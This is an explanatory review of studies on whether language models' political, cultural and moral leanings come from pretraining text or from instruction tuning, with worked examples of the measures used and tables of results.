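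Foreign policy seemed at first to be an exception, because in the first analysis the pretraining text leaned slightly against an open foreign policy while the models supported it. Ceron and colleagues found that the questionnaire's foreign policy statements were mostly about the European Union, whereas the documents covered subjects such as Guantanamo, the war in Ukraine and American trade. However, in the later count of the Olmo 2 data, 859 Dolma documents were in favour and 534 against, so the text leaned the same way as the models. The topics still differ, but the apparent disagreement seems to have depended on how the researchers classified stances.

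That classification is still imperfect. On 200 hand-labelled documents, the two language models the researchers tested for the later analysis had an average precision of 0.77 and 0.78 across the labels, where precision is the share of assigned labels that were correct. Precision was lowest on law and order, at 0.69.

Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associative rather than causal. They also can't tell whether post-training strengthened the model's leaning or made its answers more consistent. Base models answer less consistently, which alone would weaken their scores. Measuring the base model with worked examples in the prompt, as Haller and colleagues did, could help distinguish the two explanations. Establishing the cause would require a more expensive experiment, such as pretraining the same model twice, once with the heavily political documents removed.

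### Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more issues and also tested a rival explanation. They chose 32 United States Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. For each case, an existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans whether they agreed with the ruling. In one case, the Court sided with a Catholic diocese against New York's limits on religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of those surveyed, 77.4 percent of Republicans agreed with the ruling, compared with 29 percent of Democrats.

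The researchers asked eight instruction-tuned models the same questions, 30 times per case with varied wording. They searched five public corpora for relevant training text, using keywords and the names of the parties to each case. Llama 3 70B then rated how far each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's.

Two versions of the first-generation Olmo model correlated with Dolma, their pretraining corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither correlated significantly with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. Because two correlations with the same model aren't independent, Xu and colleagues compared them using a Williams test, which accounts for this. Both models matched the corpus significantly more closely than they matched any of the human groups.

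This is better evidence of mirroring than the eight-issue comparison. If the Olmo models were merely left-leaning, they should have resembled the survey's Democrats, but they did not resemble them to any significant degree. The match is still far from complete, since a correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40 percent of the variation between cases.

Results for the other models were mixed. Llama 3 70B correlated with RedPajama, a public stand-in for its training data, at 0.53 and with Democrats at 0.48, too small a difference to say which it resembled more. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the corpora linked to it. T0, an older model from the same project, correlated significantly only with the general public. GPT-4o matched three of the corpora more closely than it matched people, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training data, so it's unclear whether the model was trained on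 them. It may resemble them because large web corpora have so much in common.

All eight models had already been through post-training, so the Olmo result is compatible with a leaning that survives it. Xu and colleagues found no significant match between Olmo's opinions and its post-training data, but this is weak evidence that post-training had no effect, because the fine-tuning dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the preference dataset for only 10. Examples that never mention a court case could also shape a model's opinion of it by teaching the model a general outlook.

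### The C4 corpus

Another study, *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), found that the slant of web text depends on the subject. It analysed 15 political topics in C4, a web corpus used to train older models such as T5 and PaLM. Because a reader's politics can affect how partisan an article seems, the researchers had a language model rate documents while playing people with different political views. The text leaned clearly left on topics such as abortion, gender equality and LGBTQ rights, but was fairly balanced on economics.

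That seems to conflict with Ceron and colleagues, who found that the text in their corpora leaned clearly against free-market policies. One possible reason is that they measured stances only in documents already labelled left or right, most of which were left-leaning. A business magazine article praising competition might be labelled neutral and so excluded from the stance measurement. If so, the economic text a model is trained on could be more favourable to markets than their scores imply.

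*From Data to Model in Bias* also reports evidence that C4's slant can carry over into model answers. *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of the study, gives correlations with the corpus of 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, the second of which is not significant with 15 topics. Both are well below the correlations of around 0.9 that Ceron and colleagues found for Olmo, although C4 may be only a rough substitute for these newer models' training data.

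### Changing the text to see if the model changes

An experiment that changes only the training text can give stronger evidence than these correlations. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran one with two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning corpora from both news sites and Reddit, six in all and similar in size. They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, then further pretrained a separate copy of each model on each corpus.

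The researchers measured the models' political leanings with the Political Compass Test. GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and a classifier judged whether the response agreed with it. RoBERTa is a fill-in-the-blank model, so it completed the sentence "I ___ with this statement", and they compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose".

Left-leaning text generally moved the models towards the left and towards liberal social views, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. The largest change was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text changed it by 0.64.

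Kamal and colleagues later showed that even neutral text can change a model's answers on this test, so a small shift doesn't mean much on its own. But left- and right-leaning text generally shifted answers in opposite directions, which is harder to explain that way and is good evidence that partisan text can cause a leaning.

The size of the effect is less clear. Feng and colleagues suspected that the shifts were small because the extra training was much shorter than the original pretraining. But when they gave RoBERTa more partisan text and more passes through it, the model didn't become steadily more extreme, and its economic score stayed near the centre. Continued pretraining could also exaggerate the effect, because the model reads concentrated partisan text at the very end of training. In an ordinary pretraining corpus such as Dolma, there are more than twenty documents with no clear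 political slant for every left-leaning one.

In a later round of the experiment, the researchers trained the original RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. Some differences between the models remained. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on detecting hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. Models trained on left-leaning text were also stricter about misinformation from right-leaning outlets, and the reverse was true of models trained on right-leaning text.

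So a political leaning learned from text can persist through at least some further training. But training a model to classify posts is very different from training it to be an assistant. None of the partisan models was then trained on example conversations or on people's preferences between answers, either of which could have changed its leaning. Two copies of GPT-2, one trained on left-leaning news and the other on right-leaning news, might have ended up with much the same leanings after the same assistant training.

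## Does instruction tuning change a model's left-right position?

The idea that assistant training moves models to the left dates from the first popular chat models. Survey comparisons in early 2023 found that models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, educated Americans, and that people over 65 were among the groups whose opinions the models reflected poorly. Those models are long out of date, but newer studies have mostly found a similar lean in chat models. They disagree about whether the base models already had it.

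### Questionnaires

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Nearly all the tests placed the models left of centre. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families took the same tests and did not appear to lean left.

However, an average of 42 percent of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11 percent for the chat models. The software that matched each response to an answer option agreed with a human reader 93 percent of the time for chat models, but only 56 percent for base models. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.91 for chat models and 0.41 for base models. As a rough estimate, if the labelling errors were random, they would shrink a base model's score to a little under half that of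 a chat model with the same views, so −3.69 would become −1.7. Any random answers from the base model would move its score even closer to zero. The paper calls the base result inconclusive.

Faulborn and colleagues ran a more careful comparison of base and tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, and also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model 89 statements in three versions: the original, a rewording and one expressing the opposite political view. They introduced each version with ten different openings, nine of which let the model answer in its own words. They ran every combination three times, which produced 8,010 responses per model.

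Their score takes the share of right-wing statements a model agrees with, minus the share it disagrees with. It subtracts the same figure for left-wing statements and halves the result, giving a scale from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right). Suppose a model agrees with 60 percent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 percent, but agrees with 20 percent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60 percent. Its score is (−0.4 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.4.

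The base models all scored around zero. The tuned versions were further left in all three families, and no model was clearly on the right. The shift was moderate, since the most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the edge of the scale. GPT-4 was close to the centre, while GPT-3.5 was well to the left.

The base models scored near zero overall, but their positions varied widely with the opening of the prompt. The smaller Llama 2 base model leaned moderately left when the prompt began "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right when it began "Please respond to the provided statement". Its chat version leaned left even with the second opening, and in general no opening moved a tuned model to the right. So tuning made the answers more consistent, but that alone doesn't explain why all three model families ended up on the left.

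The study's main weakness is again that many of the base models' answers were off topic or hard to classify, which left wide margins of error around their scores. A model's score also depends on which statements it is given. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse to work shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer, but also that the government should do more to ensure everyone is provided for, which counts as a left-wing one.

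### Vocabulary, policy advice and public figures

Researchers can avoid the questionnaire problem by looking for political leanings in text that isn't a survey answer. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined three such methods with three political tests. The study covered 20 chat models, six base models and, for contrast, two models trained to be partisan, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT.

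The first method compared the models' vocabulary with the US Congress's. Rozado found the 1,000 two-word phrases that most distinguished each party's speeches, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "southern border" for Republicans. He then had the models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and measured whether their use of the phrases was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'. To check the measure, he applied it to 48 news outlets, and the results had a correlation of 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics.

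For the second method, GPT-4o-mini labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Each model wrote 30 recommendations on each of 27 topics. For the third method, GPT-4o-mini rated how positively the models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.

By all three methods, both the chat models and the base models leaned left, but the base models did so much less strongly. The base models scored close to the centre on the political tests, for which Rozado had included some neutral questions and answers in the prompt to show them what to do. In the combined ranking, every base model was less biased than every chat model.

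This suggests that a questionnaire can miss a slight left lean in a base model. But each method has problems. RightwingGPT used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, and Rozado suggests this may be because the Democratic phrases are more common in everyday English. If so, a politically neutral base model would score slightly left on vocabulary. The other two methods rely on judgements by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, which was among the more left-leaning models in the ranking.

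The partisan models show that the tests can detect a known leaning, but only in a model that writes coherently. Rozado acknowledges that base models' incoherent text could make a leaning harder to detect with every method. Post-training might therefore not have changed the models' leaning at all, and chat models might show a larger lean because they write more clearly.

### Predicting Swiss politicians' answers

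Haller and colleagues reduced the incoherence problem by using worked examples from Swiss politicians. They tested seven statements about values, using the answers of 192 members of parliament. A model's average probability of answering "yes" is its bias score plus the politicians' actual share of "yes" answers. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were as follows.

| Statement or subject | Politicians who said yes | Base model | Tuned model |
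|---|---|---|---|
| It is best for a child if one parent stays at home full-time | 30% | 51% | 3% |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them | 49% | 46% | 30% |
| The innocent have nothing to fear from state security measures | 45% | 54% | 45% |
| Free market | 62% | 63% | 66% |
| Redistribution | 48% | 51% | 53% |
| Environmental protection | 52% | 57% | 63% |
| Digitalisation offers more opportunities than risks | 89% | 65% | 90% |

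The researchers conclude that tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the direction of the bias on some. The clearest reversal was on stay-at-home parenting, where the base model overestimated agreement by 21 percentage points and the tuned model underestimated it by 26.5.

The word "reversed" is a little misleading here. The base model's average was 51 percent, which is close to even and counts as an overestimate only because most of the politicians said no. Tuning may have created a clear leaning rather than reversed an existing one. The change on digitalisation looks similar.

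The tuned 70B model moved left on the social questions of parenting and crime, but its answers on the economic questions of the free market and redistribution moved by less than 4 points, about the size of the standard error. The 8B model from the same family moved in both directions. Tuning raised its probability of answering "yes" from 65 to 83 percent on environmental protection, but also from 58 to 77 percent on the state security statement, where "yes" is the conservative answer.

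GPT-3.5 was the only model in the study that leaned mostly one way, towards liberal answers. But seven statements are too few to rule out a general shift, and a tuned model that closely follows the politicians' answers in its prompt could still lean left when the prompt doesn't include them.

### Party texts in 37 languages

Lerner and Yvon make the strongest claim that tuning changes little. They measured how well five base models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B) and their tuned versions predict political texts. The texts came from party manifestos, debates in national parliaments and the proceedings of the European Parliament, and covered 37 languages.

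In most languages, how well a model predicted a text depended significantly on which party had produced it. To compare parties across countries, the researchers grouped manifestos in ten languages into five party families. Within each language, they ranked the families by bits per character, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text divided by its length in characters. The family hardest to predict got 0 points and the easiest got 4. A model that treated all the families equally would average 2 points for each.

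| Party family | Gemma 3 4B (base → tuned) | Qwen3 8B (base → tuned) | Llama 3.1 70B (base → tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.3 → 3.0 | 3.0 → 3.2 | 3.3 → 3.1 |
| Conservative | 2.5 → 3.1 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 2.4 → 2.5 |
| Further left | 2.0 → 1.6 | 1.8 → 1.9 | 2.1 → 2.1 |
| Liberal | 1.7 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 2.0 | 1.8 → 1.7 |
| Nationalist | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.6 |

Social-democratic manifestos were usually the easiest to predict and nationalist ones the hardest, both before and after tuning. In Portugal, for example, the manifesto of the far-right party Chega was the hardest for all ten models.

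The European Parliament data allow a stricter comparison, because every sentence exists in the same 21 languages. Across the eight political groups, the perplexities of the base and tuned models had a correlation of 0.99, or 0.97 for Gemma. Groups whose speeches had higher perplexity under the base model also tended to get worse translations from the tuned model. The rank correlation between that perplexity and translation quality ranged from −0.57 to −0.95, depending on the model and the quality measure. Lerner and Yvon conclude that a model's political fairness comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects it.

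That conclusion is reasonable for translation, where some parties get worse translations and tuning doesn't fix it. It is much less convincing for a model's opinions, because the results don't follow a left-right pattern. Conservative manifestos usually ranked second, ahead of those of liberal parties and parties further left. On European Parliament speeches, the Llama 3.1 70B base model had a perplexity of 17.7 for the Socialists, 17.8 for the centre-right European People's Party, 17.9 for the Eurosceptic right-wing group Europe of Freedom and Democracy, and 21.0 for the Greens. Yet Lerner and Yvon cite early research in which ChatGPT's answers to German and Dutch voting advice questions matched the programmes of socialist and green parties. If perplexity measured the same leaning as those questions, the Greens' speeches should have been easy to predict.

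Familiarity with standard parliamentary phrases seems a better explanation. Lerner and Yvon warn that the training data may have included their test texts.

A correlation of 0.99 also doesn't show that tuning left a model's politics unchanged. The paper's perplexity scores for the base versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, which come from different companies, have a correlation of about 0.98. The same groups would therefore be hard to predict for almost any pair of these models. A better test would be to compare the party rankings of RightwingGPT and LeftwingGPT, which give opposing answers. If their rankings were the same, perplexity would be measuring something other than the views a model expresses.

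### More neutral answers

Instruction tuning also makes models more likely to give neutral answers. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked models whether they supported, opposed or were neutral towards social media posts by politicians. Tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.1 to 22.1 percent for Gemma 3 12B, and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen2.5 14B.

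Instruction tuning didn't always make the models more consistent. Agreement between answers to five wordings of the question rose from 56.9 to 61.7 percent for Llama but fell from 60.8 to 49.5 percent for Gemma. With neutral and unsure answers excluded, Gemma's agreement was almost the same before and after tuning. Most of its new inconsistency therefore came from switching between being neutral and taking a side, rather than from switching sides.

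Most of the chat models in the study still supported more posts by Democrats and opposed more posts by Republicans. The paper doesn't report that comparison for the base models, so it can't show whether tuning produced the preference. The tone of the posts may also have affected these results, because the two models the researchers examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-R1 14B, tended to oppose partisan accusations.

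In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) found an even stronger move towards neutrality in Llama 3.1 8B. The base and tuned models each continued 84 unfinished sentences. The base model took different sides on different subjects. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people", but that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model continued every political prompt with a balanced description.

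Tam also compared the two models' internal activity. Earlier work had found a direction in the tuned model's activity that separated tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democratic members. Across the 84 prompts, positions along that direction varied much less in the tuned model (standard deviation 0.07) than in the base model (0.235). Artificially strengthening a pattern linked to attacks on Joe Biden made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. But in the earlier work, pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction had produced partisan text. Tam concludes that tuning disconnected the partisan knowledge from the model's ordinary output without removing it.

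This evidence comes from one small model. Tam also notes that the direction came from the tuned model, so the base model's scores along it don't reliably measure partisanship. Still, the text samples suggest that a base model scoring near zero may be partisan in both directions, and that tuning can reduce partisanship on both sides.

Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forced-choice questions, which don't let a model give a balanced answer. That could explain part of the lean, but most of Faulborn and colleagues' prompts allowed free answers, and their tuned models still leaned left. So did the policy recommendations in Rozado's study. The type of request may matter more than the answer format. A model can describe both sides of the abortion debate without taking one, but when asked for policy recommendations, it has to choose which policies to propose.

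### A stronger signal or a push to the left?

The left lean of tuned models has two main explanations. Tuning might make a weak existing direction more consistent, or it might add a leftward shift of its own. Both explanations predict the same result on issues where the base model already leans left. Where it leans right, the first predicts a more consistent right lean, while the second predicts a shift to the left.

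In a hypothetical example, a base model scores −0.2 on welfare (slightly left) and 0.1 on crime (slightly right). If tuning only doubles each score, they become −0.4 and 0.2. If it also adds a shift of −0.3, they become −0.7 and −0.1, and the crime score moves from right to left, which doubling alone could not cause.

Several findings fit the first explanation. Rozado's base models leaned mildly left on three of the four methods, and the base version of Olmo 2 mostly took the same sides as its tuned versions, but more weakly. *Navigating the digital spectrum* describes the left-libertarian lean as a tendency of models that engage reliably with the questions. If a lean only becomes visible when a model can answer properly, base models should look more centrist than they are. Similarly, the larger chat models in the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 1.1 families all ranked as more biased than the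 smaller ones in Rozado's ranking. However, Faulborn and colleagues found that size made little difference.

The second explanation fits the Llama 2 model that, given the same opening, leaned strongly right before tuning and left after it. Plausible causes include the fine-tuning data, which for Olmo leaned further left than the pretraining text, and reward models, some of which prefer left-leaning statements. The results so far don't support the claim that a left lean is inevitable, because GPT-4 still scored near the centre after alignment training. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes that claim, the boldest version of this view, in its title.

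Xu and colleagues assume in a footnote that any shift from post-training is small. They cite the partisan pretraining experiments of Feng and colleagues, which didn't include any assistant training.

The first explanation probably accounts for a good part of the difference. Base models' answers are so noisy that their scores would be close to zero even if they had a moderate lean, and the better non-questionnaire tests do find a slight lean. But this doesn't rule out an additional push to the left from instruction tuning, and its size could easily differ between developers.

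Issues on which a base model reliably leans right would be the most informative, but there are very few of them. In the Swiss data, the smaller Llama model's conservative answer on state security became stronger after tuning, as the first explanation predicts. On stay-at-home parenting, both Llama models agreed more than the politicians did before tuning and much less afterward, as the second explanation predicts. Neither case is conclusive, because the base models were close to 50 percent on both statements and predicted individual politicians' answers to them worse than chance.

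## Do cultural and moral values survive instruction tuning?

A left-right scale misses many of the values on which countries differ, such as how much children owe their parents or how far religion should guide public life. Studies comparing these values before and after instruction tuning have mixed results. Tuning tends to bring a model's answers closer to American opinion relative to opinion in several non-Western countries, and it makes the answers much less varied. But the moral concepts learned in pretraining appear to survive, and old-fashioned moral judgments can survive too if nothing in the tuning opposes them.

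Discussions of cultural bias often merge three claims. The first is that the pretraining text over-represents some cultures. The second is that the tuning data comes from a narrow group of people, or a single AI model, and introduces that source's values. The third is that tuning narrows the range of answers, so minority views vanish even if the average answer stays the same. Any of these could be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

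### Measuring the distance to a country

The standard source of human data is the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981 and which now covers more than 120 societies. As *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) explains, Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to map countries on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Researchers can place a model on the map by asking it the same questions, but a single point can't show disagreement within a country.

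Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared whole sets of answers instead. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 353 come from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. For each question, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the options with the shares of people in a country who chose them. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for answers with no overlap:

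distance = √(H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2).

Here P is the model's set of probabilities, Q is the country's, M is the average of the two, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits.

One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.08 percent of Russians chose it. For simplicity, this example counts all other answers as choices for democracy. The model's distribution P is then (0.0135, 0.9865), the American distribution Q is (0.412, 0.588), and their average M is (0.213, 0.787). Their entropies are 0.103, 0.978 and 0.747 bits, so the distance is √(0.747 − 0.541) = 0.45, where 0.541 is the mean of the first two entropies. The same calculation for Russia gives 0.78, so the model is closer to the Americans on this question.

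However, a model that chose between the two options by flipping a coin would be only 0.08 from the Americans and 0.30 from the Russians, so it would look more representative of both countries even though its answers had nothing to do with either. In an early comparison, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) found that almost all the base models it tested were closer to American and Japanese answers than their tuned versions were. Base models often answer survey questions partly at random, which could account for some of that result.

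Researchers often measure models' moral values with questionnaires based on moral foundations theory. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models' scores differed from those of a representative American sample, and that more capable models differed more.

### Studies of finished chat models

Much of the research on culture has tested only finished chat models. Durmus and colleagues' main results come from one such model, whose answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian didn't make its answers most similar to those of Russians. Most of the model's pretraining text was in English, and most of the human feedback came from North Americans, so either could explain the result. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of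 RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This finding, reported only in a footnote, hints that the similarity to Western opinion came from somewhere else.

Newer studies also can't show which training stage a chat model's values came from. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) gave 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other chat models. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scored how appropriate chat models' answers were for Arab users, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 scored 3.92 with Arabic prompts, 3.26 with English prompts and 3.07 with Chinese prompts. These studies can show whose values an assistant expresses and how easily those values change.

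### Which cultures the training text describes

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of training and conversation data by whether they had cultural content and which places they were about. Cultural content included customs, preferences and stereotypes, as well as simpler things such as food and holidays.

Data from CulturaX, a multilingual pretraining corpus, support the claim that pretraining text over-represents some cultures. The United States accounted for 18 percent of the English-language cultural documents with an identifiable location. India came next with 8 percent, followed by the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Nigeria wasn't in the top five, although English is its official language and it has several times the population of Canada and Australia combined. Among the Spanish documents, Spain accounted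 for 32 percent and Mexico, which has a much larger population, for 13 percent.

Sahu and colleagues also found much less cultural content in the data for later training stages. It made up 65 percent of the CulturaX sample, 12 percent of the instruction-tuning data for Olmo 3, 18 percent of a popular preference dataset and less than 1 percent of a reasoning dataset. Mathematics and other technical subjects take up much of the later data.

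The size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers sampled languages other than English in equal amounts, so the 65 percent figure doesn't apply to a typical pretraining mix. They labelled only the prompts in the post-training data, and human annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural. Still, if few tuning examples concern culture, most of any change in a model's cultural values has to come from examples about other things.

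### Seven countries before and after tuning

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) is the best-known comparison of training stages. It tested nine models from the Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B families, including base models, versions after supervised fine-tuning and versions after preference optimisation. These models are now old, but few later studies have tracked opinions from so many countries through each stage.

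The researchers used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that had answers from all seven of their chosen countries. They measured each model's agreement with every country, using a metric closely related to the distance above, and compared it with the model's agreement with the United States. A positive number in the table means the model agreed more with Americans than with people in the other country.

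| Country | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat | Shift towards the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points | 4.2 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | 1.7 points |

The other models showed similar trends, all agreeing more with Nigerians than with Americans before tuning and more with Americans afterwards. The models' agreement with Germany and Australia relative to the United States didn't change significantly, and Brazil's position stayed roughly neutral. The models therefore shifted towards a group of countries that includes the United States, rather than the United States alone.

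These are differences in agreement, so they don't show whether a model moved towards American opinion or away from Nigerian opinion. They are also small, and changing the survey format alone can shift a model's answers by as much as countries differ from one another.

Tuning could also produce a similar shift by making a model's answers less varied. Suppose a base model answers yes to a question 60 percent of the time, and tuning raises this to 85 percent. Its answers are now closer to those of a country where 85 percent of people say yes than to those of one where 60 percent do, even though its usual answer is still yes. Ryan and colleagues' results don't separate this effect from a change in which values the model's answers favour.

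It is also unclear whether the people who supplied the feedback caused the shift. Human annotators supplied the preferences for Llama 2 Chat, but GPT-4 supplied them for the other three chat models, and all four moved in a similar direction. GPT-4's feedback may itself have reflected American preferences. Testing this would require training the same base model on feedback from different populations, which Ryan and colleagues did not do.

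A test of the Starling reward model suggests that a slant in the feedback doesn't always reach the chat model. Researchers collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions of 21 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling LM, the chat model trained with those rewards, ranked countries much as its base model did and showed little sign of the reward model's ranking.

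Ryan and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few questions of this kind, so the reward model's ratings of countries did not affect training. However, they ranked countries for the chat model by perplexity, which can reflect familiar wording rather than approval. The result still shows that a reward model's values can differ greatly from those of the assistant trained with it.

### Moral values

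Comparisons of moral values find large changes, but in no consistent direction. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) presents models with situations where two social roles make conflicting demands, and identifies the value each model prioritises. In situations involving family, the OLMo 2 base model prioritised benevolence, meaning care for people close to oneself, 37 percent of the time. This rose to 64 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 83 percent in the final version.

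In most other areas of life, the base model favoured universalism, which is concern for people in general, and gave some weight to conformity. Tuning changed this profile drastically, and more heavily tuned models mostly relied on benevolence, universalism and security. Values such as power and pleasure were absent in every model, including the base model, so tuning can't have caused their absence here.

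*Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and tuned models on situations where a cultural norm conflicts with what an individual wants. Tuning made the Llama model considerably more likely to put the individual's preference first, and the Qwen model slightly more likely to do so. It made the DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow the norm.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of seven base models and their tuned versions. For each moral foundation, such as care or loyalty, they recorded a model's activity on about 200 short scenarios and subtracted its average activity on contrasting ones. This gave a direction in the model's activity for that foundation. They then tested whether each direction could separate Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation from other posts.

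All five moral foundations were separable in all seven base models, so the models had learned these distinctions before any tuning. Tuning then increased the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B, and hardly changed it in Llama 3.1 70B.

When the researchers artificially strengthened one of these directions, the model's questionnaire answers moved towards the corresponding foundation, so the directions affect its judgements. The model's ability to recognise a concept such as sanctity would not be enough to show this. Tuning made the answers of the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral models easier to shift in this way, and those of the Qwen models harder. The concepts survived tuning in every model family, although their influence on the answers changed.

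*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced phrases in OLMo 2's moral answers back to its training data. For answers in English, 96.4 percent of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8 percent from post-training. For answers in other languages, a larger share came from the later stages of training. This is weaker evidence of pretraining's influence than it seems, because pretraining also supplies nearly all of the text, and 2.8 percent may be a disproportionately large share for post-training. The model can also learn a phrase from one document and the moral verdict from another.

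### Models trained on historical text

Modern training corpora resemble one another, which makes it hard to tell whether a model's values come from its training text or its developer. Models trained only on old texts avoid this problem, because many moral views in those texts differ sharply from those of today's developers.

Pretraining on historical texts clearly passes on their values. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model, trained on texts up to 1840, that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two models trained on Polish texts published before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", the smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. Given a neutral newspaper opening, the larger model produced a birth notice, so the prejudice depended at least partly on the prompt.

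The most useful example for instruction tuning is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). To turn it into a chat model, they first fine-tuned it on examples drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then used preference optimisation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and fine-tuned it again on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that the AI feedback inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version answered in lists after this stage, like a modern web article.

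Talkie's moral views proved harder to change. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had the tuned model complete sentences based on old opinion polls. Its completions described spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful". The researchers sampled each answer repeatedly and prioritized the most frequent position, so these answers were probably not rare.

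The modern judge therefore changed the model's manner but left some of its most dated opinions in place. It rated how well talkie followed instructions and did not assess whether its morals were acceptable. The result also fits Marks and colleagues' idea that post-training selects a character from the pretraining text, since a corpus that ends in 1930 contains no modern assistant to select.

However, Yakura and colleagues did not compare talkie's verdicts with those of its base model, and the first fine-tuning examples also came from old books, which may have helped preserve the period's values. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" with the same architecture, trained on web text. A much stronger test would be to put both base models through identical post-training and compare their moral verdicts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to keep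 modern influence out of the tuning, by restricting the example answers to vocabulary from historical documents.

### The same average, fewer views

Suppose 100 people rate from 1 to 5 how strongly adults are obliged to care for their parents, and a base model reproduces their answers exactly. Tuning then changes the model's answers as follows.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
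|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and base model | 15 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 3.0 | 1.26 |
| Tuned model | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.45 |

The tuned model has kept only about a third of the original spread (0.45 / 1.26 = 0.35), and the views of the 30 people at the two extremes have disappeared. Comparing only the averages would not reveal this, because they are unchanged.

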